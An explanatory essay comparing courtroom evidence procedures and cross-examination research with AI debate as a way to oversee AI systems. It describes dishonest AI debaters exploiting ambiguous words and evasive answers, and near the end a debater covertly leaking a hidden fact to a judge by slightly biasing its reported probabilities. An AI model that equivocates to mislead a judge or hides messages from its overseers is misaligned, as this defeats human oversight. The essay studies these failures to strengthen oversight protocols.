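*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) summarises experiments by Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) that had a right answer. One party, "Mr. Right", deserved to win, and the other, "Mr. Wrong", had information that would discredit his own case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the evidence and a referee listened in silence until it was time to decide. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

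If only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the damaging information, the inquisitorial referee uncovered it more often and decided more accurately than the adversarial procedure did. If Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts. This may be because a party with a clue knows what to ask, while a party without one has little advantage over a neutral questioner.

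Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that when the decisive fact stayed hidden, adversarial referees were more inclined than inquisitorial ones to split the disputed money equally. Inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases, according to Guerra and colleagues. That contradicts a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin, in which an adversarial judge draws useful conclusions from a party's silence.

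For AI debate, this makes the opponent's knowledge as important as its motivation. When both debaters can read the same story, the honest opponent has much more than a clue. It may have less than a clue if the proposer reached its answer through long private calculations or read documents the opponent never saw. The opponent could then be determined to win and still not know where to look.

### Why pay for partisans at all?

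The best-known theoretical case for partisans is Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999). It starts from the constraint that the person who hires an investigator may be able to reward only the final decision, not the effort or quality of the search.

Suppose a decision-maker can choose option A, choose option B or leave things as they are. There may be evidence for A and evidence for B, and an investigator can search for each. Each search costs the investigator K and succeeds with probability x, independently of the other. If only one search succeeds, the decision-maker picks the option that search supports. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the decision-maker leaves things as they are, as happens when both fail.

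Now suppose one neutral investigator should do both searches. Paying for a decision to leave things as they are would reward doing nothing, so the investigator gets a bonus w only when the decision is A or B. One search earns the bonus with probability x. Two searches earn it with probability 2x(1 − x), because a second success wipes out the first. The second search is therefore worth doing only if

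x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K

If x is one half or more, no bonus is large enough. The investigator does better by finding evidence for one side and stopping.

With two advocates, each gets a bonus only if their own option wins. If the other advocate is searching, the condition becomes

x(1 − x)w ≥ K

which is always possible to satisfy and needs a smaller bonus. For example, let K be 1 and x be 0.3. The neutral investigator needs a bonus of about 8.3, and the expected cost of the two searches is 3.5. Each advocate needs about 4.8, and the expected cost is 2, which just covers their effort.

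The advantage comes from removing a conflict of interest. An advocate for A never has a reason to stop looking for evidence for A, while a neutral investigator who finds evidence then has a reason not to look further. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of this work, reaches the same conclusion about cost when payment can depend on the information provided as well as on the decision.

This fits debate training closely, because the judge's verdict is often the only reward available. It is also a more exact version of Michael and colleagues' reason for not training an AI magistrate. But the calculation assumes that the evidence is genuine and the decision-maker interprets it correctly. It explains why partisans would make the effort to search for evidence, but doesn't address how they affect a judge they can mislead.

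Other models are less favourable to partisans. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial court, which weighs the most favourable item of evidence from each side, with an inquisitorial court, which averages a neutral sample. The parties are better informed than the inquisitorial court, but that court is neutral, and neither procedure is better in all circumstances.

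Guerra and colleagues model a trial as a spending contest over a sum D. The judge's own inquiry gives the side that is in the right a head start worth h, and the two sides together spend D − h on average. If h is zero, they spend D, and each side wins half the time whoever is right. With a larger head start, the right side wins more often and less money is wasted. The model assumes that the judge's inquiry favours the truth, so it cannot show that inquisitorial courts are more accurate. But it does show that competition does not help the right side win unless the truth already has some advantage. In AI debate, that advantage has to come from lies being harder to defend than to refute.

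### Tests that courts cannot run

AI researchers can routinely check verdicts against known answers, which Damaska could only propose. Michael and colleagues took their questions from a reading test, choosing ones that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone with unlimited time got right. The researchers could therefore mark every verdict as right or wrong without asking a second judge.

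They could also look for the causes of mistakes. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates between people, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too early, either after a single round or just after changing their mind. A rule could address the second problem, for example by guaranteeing a reply after the judge changes sides. A court can't study its mistakes this way if it doesn't know which of its verdicts are wrong.

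The same experiment shows why results from human advocates need retesting with machines. When GPT-4, a 2023 model, did the arguing, debate was no more accurate than consultancy. Michael and colleagues thought the model may have been too weak at both arguing and deceiving for an opponent to make a difference. Current models are far more capable, so that result may no longer hold.

Developers can also repeat a debate with only one rule changed. Unlike a human juror, a model can judge the second version with no memory of the first. Running thousands of such pairs would reveal effects too small to detect in a mock trial with a few hundred students.

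These tests require questions that somebody can answer with confidence, but debate is meant to supervise work that people cannot check. In the reading experiments, the judge is weaker only because the researchers withheld the story. A rule that helps a judge who lacks a document may not help one who couldn't follow the reasoning even with every document. Where no answer key exists, developers would have to rely on agreement between judges. They would then face the same problem as Kalven and Zeisel, because judges can agree and all be wrong, as the six AI judges were when the same jargon misled them.

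## Does cross-examination help courts tell true testimony from false?

Lawyers cross-examine the other side's witnesses to draw out facts that help their own client and to discredit testimony that hurts the client. In *Disorder in the courtroom?*, Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012) explain that most of the questions are leading, meaning they suggest the answer the lawyer wants, because an open question would let the witness add something damaging. Defenders of the practice expect it to reveal what a partisan left out, as well as to expose false testimony.

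The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Courts have quoted this praise ever since, but they seldom quote his warning that a lawyer can also use cross-examination to "make the truth appear like falsehood". *The Great Engine That Couldn't* (Epstein, 2007) criticises a 1981 US Supreme Court decision that relied on Wigmore's praise and treated cross-examination as enough protection against mistaken eyewitnesses. The historian John Langbein, whose work Epstein discusses, explained the rise of cross-examination by English defence lawyers in the 18th century as a response to fraudulent evidence and corrupt witnesses. Mistaken eyewitnesses are a different problem because they sincerely believe what they say, so cross-examination has no lie to expose.

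### What questioning does to a witness's answers

In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011), 22 students watched a video of a staged theft, and a trainee barrister cross-examined them about four weeks later. The barrister used ordinary courtroom techniques to try to change four points in each student's account. *The effect of cross-examination style questions on adult eyewitness accuracy* (Wade and Spearing, 2022) reports that 73% of the students changed at least one of the four, and accuracy fell by 26%. The students changed correct answers as well as wrong ones. The sample was small, and there was no comparison group that wasn't cross-examined, so some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting.

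Children change their answers more easily under cross-examination. Zajac and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer interviewed them about the trip and asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a recording of the interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. If a child remembered trying on handcuffs, for example, the interviewer suggested that somebody had told the child to say so. 85% of the children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, and their final accuracy was no better than chance. Nine- and ten-year-olds did somewhat better but still changed 43% of their right answers.

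Later experiments narrowed down the cause. Children's accuracy fell when an interviewer repeated the original questions, but it fell several times as much under cross-examination, even when that took place within days of the first interview. When someone else asked the plain questions again a week after the cross-examination, accuracy returned to its earlier level. The children had still remembered the visit but had gone along with the interviewer. An AI developer can put the same question to a fresh copy of a debater, which a court cannot do with a witness.

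These experiments exaggerate how often lawyers challenge witnesses in real trials. The interviewers challenged every answer, while a lawyer challenges only those that hurt the client and may have good grounds for doing so. In a study where experienced trial lawyers questioned children without a script, many children who had come to believe false suggestions gave accurate accounts under cross-examination. But only 12 children took part, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

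In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey give stronger evidence that questioning can undo a lie. They coached some children to report a misdeed that the children had not seen, or to deny one that they had. Most complied in the first interview. Those who had lied then told the truth more often under cross-examination than under a second round of ordinary questions, much as Wigmore would have expected. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to take back true accusations.

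A change of story is therefore useful to a court only if false testimony changes more often than true testimony. Wade and Spearing's work with adults shows how large that difference has to be. In their first experiment, 151 people watched a series of pictures of a woman stealing from a university department and answered twenty simple questions about it. A few days later they answered twenty more, most of them phrased in ways that lawyers use. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and only 32% of their right ones. But about 77% of their first answers had been right, so more right answers changed than wrong ones. 724 right answers became wrong and 369 wrong answers became right, which means that about two thirds of the changed answers had been right at first.

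Some of that loss comes from confusing grammar. Wade and Spearing asked questions of the form "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?" If the lockers in the pictures were blue, they counted "no" as correct, although many people would say "yes" and mean the same thing. Leading questions did little or no harm. In a second experiment, with 352 people, the leading questions always suggested a wrong answer, and people still answered them more accurately than simple questions. Adults may find it easier to resist a suggestion in an online questionnaire than one from a barrister in the same room.

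### Can the people watching tell the difference?

Even if cross-examination makes witnesses less accurate, it could help a court by showing the fact-finder whom to believe. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, tested this on a common source of error, in which an officer lets slip to an eyewitness that they picked the right person from a police lineup. They describe an earlier experiment in which 352 people watched security footage of a gunman and picked someone from a lineup that did not include him. Those who were told they had identified the suspect later recalled being more certain, having a better view and paying closer attention than those who were told nothing.

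People can normally distinguish accurate eyewitnesses from mistaken ones to some extent, but such feedback makes it harder. Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested whether cross-examination would restore this ability. They had 128 people evaluate testimony from accurate and mistaken eyewitnesses, some of whom had received the feedback. Some evaluators saw only the questioning by the witness's own side, while others also saw the cross-examination.

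The cross-examination led most of the witnesses to admit that the feedback might have influenced some or all of what they remembered. But evaluators who saw the cross-examination were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. A likely reason is that an accurate witness who heard the same praise could truthfully make the same admission. With 128 evaluators, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

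Expecting cross-examination can also make a mistaken witness more convincing. In a 1981 experiment that Lebensfeld and Smalarz review, people saw a staged theft and tried to identify the thief. Someone playing a prosecutor then told half of them to rehearse their answers because the defence would try to discredit them. Among witnesses who had picked the wrong person, those who had prepared were significantly more confident under questioning.

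Expert witnesses pose a different problem, since jurors may not understand a flaw even when a lawyer exposes it. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises an experiment by Chorn and Kovera (2019), in which 192 mock jurors heard a psychologist testify about an intelligence test. The researchers varied the test's reliability, whether the psychologist had known what result to expect (which can bias the scoring), and whether the cross-examination dealt with these points. In one version, the psychologist admitted that the result could be invalid because she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes.

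The informed questions did not help jurors distinguish good testing from bad. In two earlier studies, cross-examination had taught jurors to notice a missing control group, a flaw that laypeople grasp more easily. Chorn and Kovera acknowledge that different questions might have worked. But their expert had explained the concepts and applied them directly to the test, and they could not see what else a lawyer could add within a cross-examination.

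### When watching a witness replaces testing the evidence

American courts usually defend cross-examination by saying that it lets jurors watch the witness's demeanour: tone, gaze, posture and composure under pressure. *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials* (Griffin, 2024) argues that this trust in demeanour is misplaced and crowds out better ways of testing evidence.

The first part of the argument rests on lie-detection research, including a 2003 analysis of 116 studies that found nonverbal behaviour is mostly unrelated to lying. In surveys, people claim they can detect 82% of lies in conversation, but ordinary observers, police officers and trial judges all do about as well as chance. Observers who read a transcript or listen to a recording do better than those who watch without sound. In one set of experiments, observers judged women's honesty more accurately when the women wore veils, perhaps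 because the observers paid more attention to the words. An AI judge reading a written debate has no gaze or posture to misread, although the jargon experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that style can mislead readers too.

Griffin then shows how far courts accept a witness's presence in place of a real test of the testimony. In a Louisiana murder case, *State v. White*, the main evidence was a recorded police interview in which a witness accused the defendant. The witness then lost his memory in an unrelated accident. At the trial he could give his age and address and recognise himself in the recording, but he remembered neither the shooting nor the interview, so no question from the defence could have shown whether the accusation was true. The court let the jury see the recording, and an appeal court upheld the conviction because the witness had appeared and the jury could observe him.

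According to Griffin, confidence in cross-examination does harm in three ways. Courts admit accusations that nobody has tested in substance. They interpret a defendant's right to confront the prosecution's witnesses as little more than a right to see them in person, when it could include access to the reports and resources needed to question them effectively. And appeal courts cite the cross-examination as a reason not to examine other errors at the trial.

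Griffin adds that the worst errors often come from witnesses who believe what they say. DNA evidence has cleared hundreds of convicted people, and researchers have not traced any of those wrongful convictions to an out-of-court statement by someone the defence could not question. Many of the mistaken witnesses testified in person. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the rules of evidence already keep many out-of-court statements from juries, so fewer convictions could depend on them. It still shows that cross-examination failed to catch many serious mistakes.

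Griffin does not want lawyers to ask fewer questions. Keeping an invented story consistent takes effort, so detailed questions about its content can catch a liar. The research on demeanour is evidence against judging witnesses by how they look while answering, but it does not establish how well a fact-finder could detect lies by concentrating on the answers.

### A model of partisan questioning

Wigmore himself conceded that people had given little thought to why cross-examination should work. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, offer a mathematical theory. In their model, nobody can forge evidence, but either side can hide it. A dispute between a plaintiff and a defendant goes through these steps:

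1. Each side decides how much effort to put into looking for evidence, and may or may not find it.
2. Each side chooses what to show the fact-finder.
3. If the plaintiff shows favourable evidence and the defendant has nothing to set against it, the defendant's lawyer cross-examines.
4. If the procedure allows it, the plaintiff's lawyer then conducts a redirect examination to repair the damage.
5. The fact-finder rules for the side more likely to be right. At exactly 50%, the defendant wins.

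The evidence may consist of one item or two. The first is informative but sometimes misleading, while the second, if it exists, is conclusive. If the plaintiff finds both and the second favours the defendant, the plaintiff shows only the first. The fact-finder then cannot tell whether the plaintiff has shown everything or is hiding the second item.

Cross-examination is an imperfect test of whether the plaintiff is hiding something. A share α of honest plaintiffs fail it because clever questions make them look evasive, and a larger share β of plaintiffs who are hiding something also fail. The lawyer can raise both shares by asking tougher questions, but the fact-finder knows that tough questions also trip up honest people, so each failure then counts for less. A lawyer who only wants to win asks the toughest questions for which a failure still persuades the fact-finder. At that level of toughness,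 a failure leaves the fact-finder exactly 50% confident that the plaintiff is hiding something.

For a simple example, suppose the fact-finder is 70% sure of the plaintiff's case, and the plaintiff deserves to lose only if he is hiding something. Without cross-examination the plaintiff wins, and the fact-finder is wrong 30% of the time. After a failed test, the fact-finder's belief in the plaintiff's case is

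0.7α / (0.7α + 0.3β)

If 70 of 100 plaintiffs are honest, and questioning causes a fraction α of the honest plaintiffs and β of the dishonest ones to fail, then a plaintiff who fails is equally likely to be honest or dishonest when β is 7/3 of α. For example, when α is 2/7 and β is 2/3, 20 honest and 20 dishonest plaintiffs fail, and the defendant wins those 40 cases. Of the other 60 plaintiffs, 50 are honest, so belief that the plaintiff is honest rises from 70% to 83.3% and the plaintiff wins.

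| Outcome of the questioning | Cases out of 100 | Belief in the plaintiff's case | Winner | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 40 | 50% | Defendant | 20 |
| Fails | 60 | 83.3% | Plaintiff | 10 |

There are still 30 wrong verdicts. Before, all 30 favoured plaintiffs who should have lost. Now 10 do, and the other 20 go against plaintiffs who should have won. Accuracy stays the same because the questioning changes the verdict only in cases where the fact-finder ends up at 50%, and in those cases either verdict is wrong half the time. By using the test to win more often, the lawyer has removed any help it could have given the fact-finder.

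### How redirect examination changes the result

Of the 40 plaintiffs who failed, some gave one awkward answer that a fuller explanation would clear up, while others contradicted themselves repeatedly. A cross-examiner avoids the question that would let a witness explain, but the plaintiff's own lawyer can ask it on redirect examination.

Suppose redirect examination rescues 15 of the 40 plaintiffs, 12 of them honest and 3 hiding something. The fact-finder now has good reason to rule for those 15, since 80% of them deserve to win. The other 25, 8 honest and 17 not, still lose. Wrong verdicts for plaintiffs rise from 10 to 13, but wrong verdicts against them drop from 20 to 8, so the total falls from 30 to 21.

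In Fluet and Lanzi's full model, the mere possibility of redirect examination leads a cross-examiner to ask narrower questions, because they expect the other lawyer to undo any unfair damage. The result is the same as if a neutral fact-finder had done the questioning with the same tools. A trial judge could therefore ask the follow-up questions in place of the other lawyer, as happens in some legal systems, and a rebuttal turn could serve a similar purpose in an AI debate.

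### Why both sides may look for less evidence

So far the example has taken the evidence as given. But both sides expect the questioning when they decide how hard to search for evidence, and both search less because of it. The defendant can rely on cross-examination instead of finding evidence against the plaintiff's case, and the plaintiff gains less from finding evidence that a tough examiner may defeat anyway. With cross-examination alone, the fact-finder therefore has less evidence to decide on and the questioning adds nothing, so the fact-finder makes more mistakes than with no questioning at all.

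Redirect examination makes the questioning informative, but it only partly restores the incentive to search. Fluet and Lanzi give a numerical example in which each side is equally likely to be right at the outset, and a fact-finder who saw all the evidence would decide correctly 85% of the time. They compare a setting where a plaintiff's answers seldom look suspicious with one where those answers often do, whether or not the plaintiff is hiding anything.

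| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | 76.8% |
| Answers seldom look suspicious: cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 73.7% |
| Answers seldom look suspicious: with redirect | 84% | 41% | 5% | 77.4% |
| Answers often look suspicious: cross-examination only | 76% | 13% | 65% | 71.7% |
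| Answers often look suspicious: with redirect | 83% | 38% | 19% | 76.0% |

Cross-examination alone gives the worst verdicts in both settings. Adding redirect examination makes verdicts slightly better than no questioning in the first setting and slightly worse in the second. These results depend on the costs and probabilities that Fluet and Lanzi chose, so they illustrate what can happen and are not estimates for real courts. Less searching also saves money, so a court might accept a small loss of accuracy in return.

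The model assumes that fact-finders know exactly how often honest people stumble under tough questions and discount each failure accordingly, but the mock jurors and evaluators in the experiments showed little sign of such skill. A fact-finder who underestimates how often honest people stumble would rule against the plaintiff even when most of those who stumble are honest. The cross-examiner could then ask even tougher questions, and total errors would rise above 30% instead of only shifting from one party to the other.

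## How does cross-examination work in an AI debate?

In an AI debate, a debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent, saved before the opponent knew how the debate would go. OpenAI researchers proposed this rule because dishonest debaters in their physics debates kept changing what their words meant. Strong mathematical results support the rule, but there is very little experimental evidence for it.

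### A phrase with two meanings

Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion Y by arguing that X is true and that X implies Y. The debater chooses an X with two meanings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes X, the debater adopts the first meaning. If the opponent disputes the step from X to Y, the debater switches to the second.

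In one example, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The air escapes, and the question is whether the water spills over. It does not, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and losing the air hardly changes the iceberg's weight. The dishonest debater argues that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, so it displaces more water and the tub overflows.

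"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, or the ice together with the air bubble. More of the ice ends up under water, but the bubble no longer takes up space there, so the total displacement stays the same.

An honest debater can explain that the opponent has changed what a word means, but the rules allowed only 250 characters for an argument, and the judge would have to remember how the opponent used the word in an earlier round. The team found that such explanations sometimes worked, but not reliably. Asking for a definition in the open debate doesn't help much either, because by then the opponent knows which step is under attack and can pick the meaning that protects it.

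Judges also can't just rule against whoever is vague, because an honest debater with 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept will be vague too. Even an iceberg's "displacement" has more than two meanings, since it might refer to the space the ice takes up under water, the amount of water its weight pushes aside, or the air it displaces.

### Questioning a copy from an earlier point

The solution that Barnes and Christiano describe is to save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit. The team's detailed rules worked like this:

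1. The questioner picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the debater who wrote that text, restored to the moment just after writing it, answers in at most 200 characters.
3. The questioner may put the same question to fresh copies a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show.
4. The chosen question and answer go into the transcript in place of an argument from the questioner.

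The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what a debater chooses to quote.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the volume of ice. The honest debater can use either answer.

| The copy's answer | Where the argument fails | What the honest debater does |
|---|---|---|
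| Only the ice | The step from greater displacement to spilling | Points out that water spills only if the total displacement increases |
| The ice and the air | The claim that displacement increases | Points out that the air escapes and does not sink with the ice |
| Neither, or no clear answer | Not yet clear | Rephrases the question, then quotes the replies as evidence of evasion |

Under cross-examination, a dishonest debater can settle on one meaning from the start, which leaves a false step for the opponent to attack. If its copies instead give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

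The team thought that a successful dishonest strategy, if there is one, would probably combine evasion with inconsistency. Its answer to evasion was that nobody can argue for a conclusion without making specific claims. If a copy of the debater refuses to say whether a claim is true, the debater cannot safely rely on it later, because the opponent can quote the refusal.

Letting a debater ask a question ten times and show the judge only one answer can also hurt an honest opponent. Suppose the honest debater's copies misunderstand a question 5% of the time. Ten attempts will then produce at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time, and a dishonest debater can quote that one. Seeing all ten answers would help the judge tell an occasional mistake from a habit of changing meanings.

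The closest courtroom equivalent to a saved copy is a witness's earlier statement, but that covers only the questions asked at the time. Witnesses also hear the questions one at a time and can often guess what the lawyer will ask next. A saved copy has no memory of earlier pressure, but a leading question could still mislead it, as leading questions misled the children in the police-station experiment.

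### Trying the rule with people

People cannot be copied, so the team designed two substitutes. In the first, human debaters tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they would answer questions. If an answer still surprises a debater, the debate goes back to the point where the disputed phrase first appeared, and that debater may choose different moves. This depends on good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back.

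The other substitute gives each debater a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement. The teammate answers the question, so debaters have a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean. In an earlier version, both the debater and the teammate answered, and the challenging team won if one of its members could tell which answer came from the teammate, but a losing team could issue a challenge and win half the time by guessing. The researchers had not tried the idea when they published it.

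The practical support for cross-examination came from a handful of examples. One was a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 10. The right answer is four, but the dishonest debater claimed five, including two "between 5 and 10". A copy of that debater then had to say whether "between" included 5. Including 5 would mean the debater had counted it twice, once in each half of the range, while excluding it would leave only one prime, 7, in the upper half. The copy excluded 5, and the honest debater attacked the false count.

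The team said the rule seemed to help in practice, and its examples show how the rule can expose a particular trick. But the team did not report how often judges were right with and without the rule, so its evidence doesn't establish that judges make fewer mistakes overall when debaters can use it.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The mathematical case for cross-examination is much stronger. Irving and colleagues showed that perfect debaters can lead a judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so for a problem of size 100, it could have 2¹⁰⁰ lines, which is more than a million trillion trillion. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and computer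 scientists generally believe it includes much more.

A judge can't read such a proof, and the debaters can't write it out. To see how copies help, suppose the dishonest debater claims that a computation of 2ⁿ steps ends in a certain result. The computer's memory at any one step may hold more information than the whole debate transcript, so the debater can describe it only vaguely. In the basic game, the honest debater would ask for a description of the memory halfway through and then attack whichever half contains the error. But many different memory states fit a vague description. Some follow correctly from the beginning and others lead correctly to the end, so the dishonest debater can defend either half by switching between them.

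With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy from the start of the debate for any single digit of the memory at any step. The copy has no information about what happened later in the debate, so its usual answers do not depend on which half is under attack. Together, these answers form a complete record of the computation, though nobody writes it out. If the final result is wrong, that record must contain a faulty step.

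The honest debater now steers the debate towards that step by repeatedly halving the range, until only a few digits matter and the judge can check them. If the dishonest debater changes a digit to make the last step look correct, the honest debater asks several early copies for the same digit and shows the judge that they disagree.

This works only if the honest debater can already locate the faulty step, because it could never search 2ⁿ steps by asking about them one at a time. So the proof assumes that each debater can predict how the other would answer any question, or at least how often it would give each answer. The team based this assumption on both debaters being copies of the same model and therefore having the same knowledge.

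Even if the debaters are two copies of the same model, one that has carefully worked out its own case may know little about its opponent's, because the copies can spend their time on different things. One suggested remedy is to run both debaters on a single shared computation, with a separate output for each side, so that each can use what the other works out.

The proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could make up for their limits with clever ways of representing huge problems, but later called this hope "overly optimistic". A debater with limited computing power may know that an enormous argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could then trust only conclusions that the honest debater has enough computing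 power to verify. This reduces debate from the complexity class NEXP to a far smaller one called MA, in which a computer can quickly check a short proof with the help of random choices.

The team also worried that training might never settle on honest play, or on any other strategy. A debater benefits if its opponent cannot predict its answers, but its own copies must still agree with one another. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners cannot coordinate secretly and lose unless they make the same move. It suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would be content to keep.

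### A protocol for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest debater can win with limited computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, while the judge needs far less.

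The debate has to be about a procedure with written instructions, some of which call for human judgment. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse the remaining studies statistically. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires human judgment.

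If people always gave the same answer to the same question, debater A could write out every step, debater B could point to one mistake, and the judge could check only that step. The researchers call this simple protocol cross-examination, although B doesn't ask anything. Their definition lets the debaters and the judge question independent copies, and lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript. This protocol uses only the selective reading.

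Cross-examination saves the judge a great deal of time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation made of s simple logical operations with two inputs each, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a billion operations, that is about 33 bits. Thirty of them give the location of the alleged mistake, and the other three give A's values for that operation's two inputs and its result.

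Real people disagree with one another, so the main protocol treats each human judgment as random. Debater A claims that the procedure would end in "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and B disputes this. They go through the procedure one step at a time:

1. A reports the probability that the next step comes out as "yes", given the steps so far. For a study on caffeine, this might be a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw.
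2. A asks an independent copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks an independent copy of A for another.
3. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If the result is no greater than A's reported probability, A records "yes" for this step, and otherwise "no".
4. B either lets the debate continue or challenges A's probability.
5. If B challenges, the judge collects many human judgments on that one step. B wins if the share of "yes" answers is too far from the probability A reported, and A wins if it is close enough.
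6. If B never challenges, the result A recorded for the last step decides the debate.

The random numbers stop either debater from choosing the outcome of a step. If either A's copy or B's copy picks its number fairly, the combined number is random whatever the other copy picks. A dishonest debater can still report a false probability, but the opponent can challenge it.

These copies only supply random numbers, while those in the physics debates are asked what an earlier phrase meant. An ordinary random number generator could supply the numbers instead, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used outside randomness when they wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The theorem is therefore not evidence that questioning a debater's copies about its argument works.

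### What the guarantee costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that A wins at least 60% of the time if A is honest and its claim is right, and at most 40% of the time if B is honest and A's claim is wrong. Repeating the debate several times and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable.

The cost depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the procedure's final answer is to small changes in human judgment. If K is 1, shifting the probability of every single judgment by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of a final "yes" by less than one point. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and uses it to fix both how accurate A must be and how many judgments the judge collects:

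tolerance = 1 / (4d)

number of judgments = 192 d² ln 100

With K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The judge needs about 19.9 million human judgments to settle one challenge. In the caffeine example, the judge would have to ask nearly 20 million people whether a single study has a clear flaw, just to tell a true probability of 75% from 75.2%.

A challenge requires the same number of judgments whether the procedure has a thousand steps or a trillion, which is what the researchers set out to achieve. But that number grows with the square of K, which measures how much small changes in the probabilities of individual judgments can change the outcome. Suppose a plan succeeds only if a hundred separate judgments all come out "yes". If each is certain to do so, the plan always succeeds, but if each has a 99% chance, it succeeds only 37% of the time. For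 this plan, K is about 100, and a single challenge would take roughly 200 billion judgments.

The debaters also need a lot of computation. For a procedure of 1,000 steps with K = 1, an honest debater would take about 50 million samples at every step. Each sample is the model's own prediction of what a person would say, so sampling uses computing power but no human time. A model that could state the probability directly could skip the sampling, but would have to be accurate to within about 1/1,200.

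The proof's constants could be changed to require fewer judgments. If d were 15 instead of 150, the tolerance would be 1/60 and the judge would need about 200,000 judgments, a hundredth as many. The same proof would still give the honest debater at least a 54% chance of winning. But 200,000 is far more judgments than any developer could collect for an ordinary training example. A developer could also use only a few raters per challenge and rely on their random errors to average out over many debates, but the theorem would no longer guarantee the result of any single debate.

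More efficient sampling would not remove the other assumptions. The debaters must predict human judgment very accurately on any question that comes up. People must be able, in principle, to check the procedure by reading every step, which excludes anything a model knows but cannot spell out. The proof allows for random disagreement between people but treats their average answer as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions, which is the kind of error that debaters learn to exploit.

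Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to having a second debater. They doubt that two AI systems will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. Instead, they have a single AI system prove its answer to a judge, who checks a sample of the human judgments it relied on. This works if changing a small share of those judgments would not change the answer. If the answer would stay the same with errors in 1% of them, the judge needs on the order of a hundred checks, multiplied by a constant that depends on how much certainty the judge wants.

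The method does not cover every procedure. In some, one wrong judgment among thousands could reverse the answer, and a judge checking a sample would probably miss it. A second debater is most useful for these procedures, because an opponent who knows where the error is can point it out to the judge.

### Winning while conveying something else

Even if the protocol produces the right verdict, a debater may have some choice about how to reach it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, asked what a debater could do with that freedom. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is using only true evidence, but choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also forms an impression of who was to blame, which nobody asked about and the opponent had no reason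 to dispute.

A mathematical test of the idea uses the doubly-efficient protocol. Debater A knows a hidden fact unrelated to the question. If the fact is true, A adds a small amount Δ to every probability it reports, and if it is false, A subtracts Δ. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the procedure itself ends in "yes". But over T steps, the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript reveals much of it.

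With K = 1, the largest bias this result allows is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.8 million steps, so a debate would have to be extremely long for a debater to convey even one yes-or-no fact this way. Holland and colleagues also measure how much information the transcript contains, whether or not a judge would notice it or be influenced by it.

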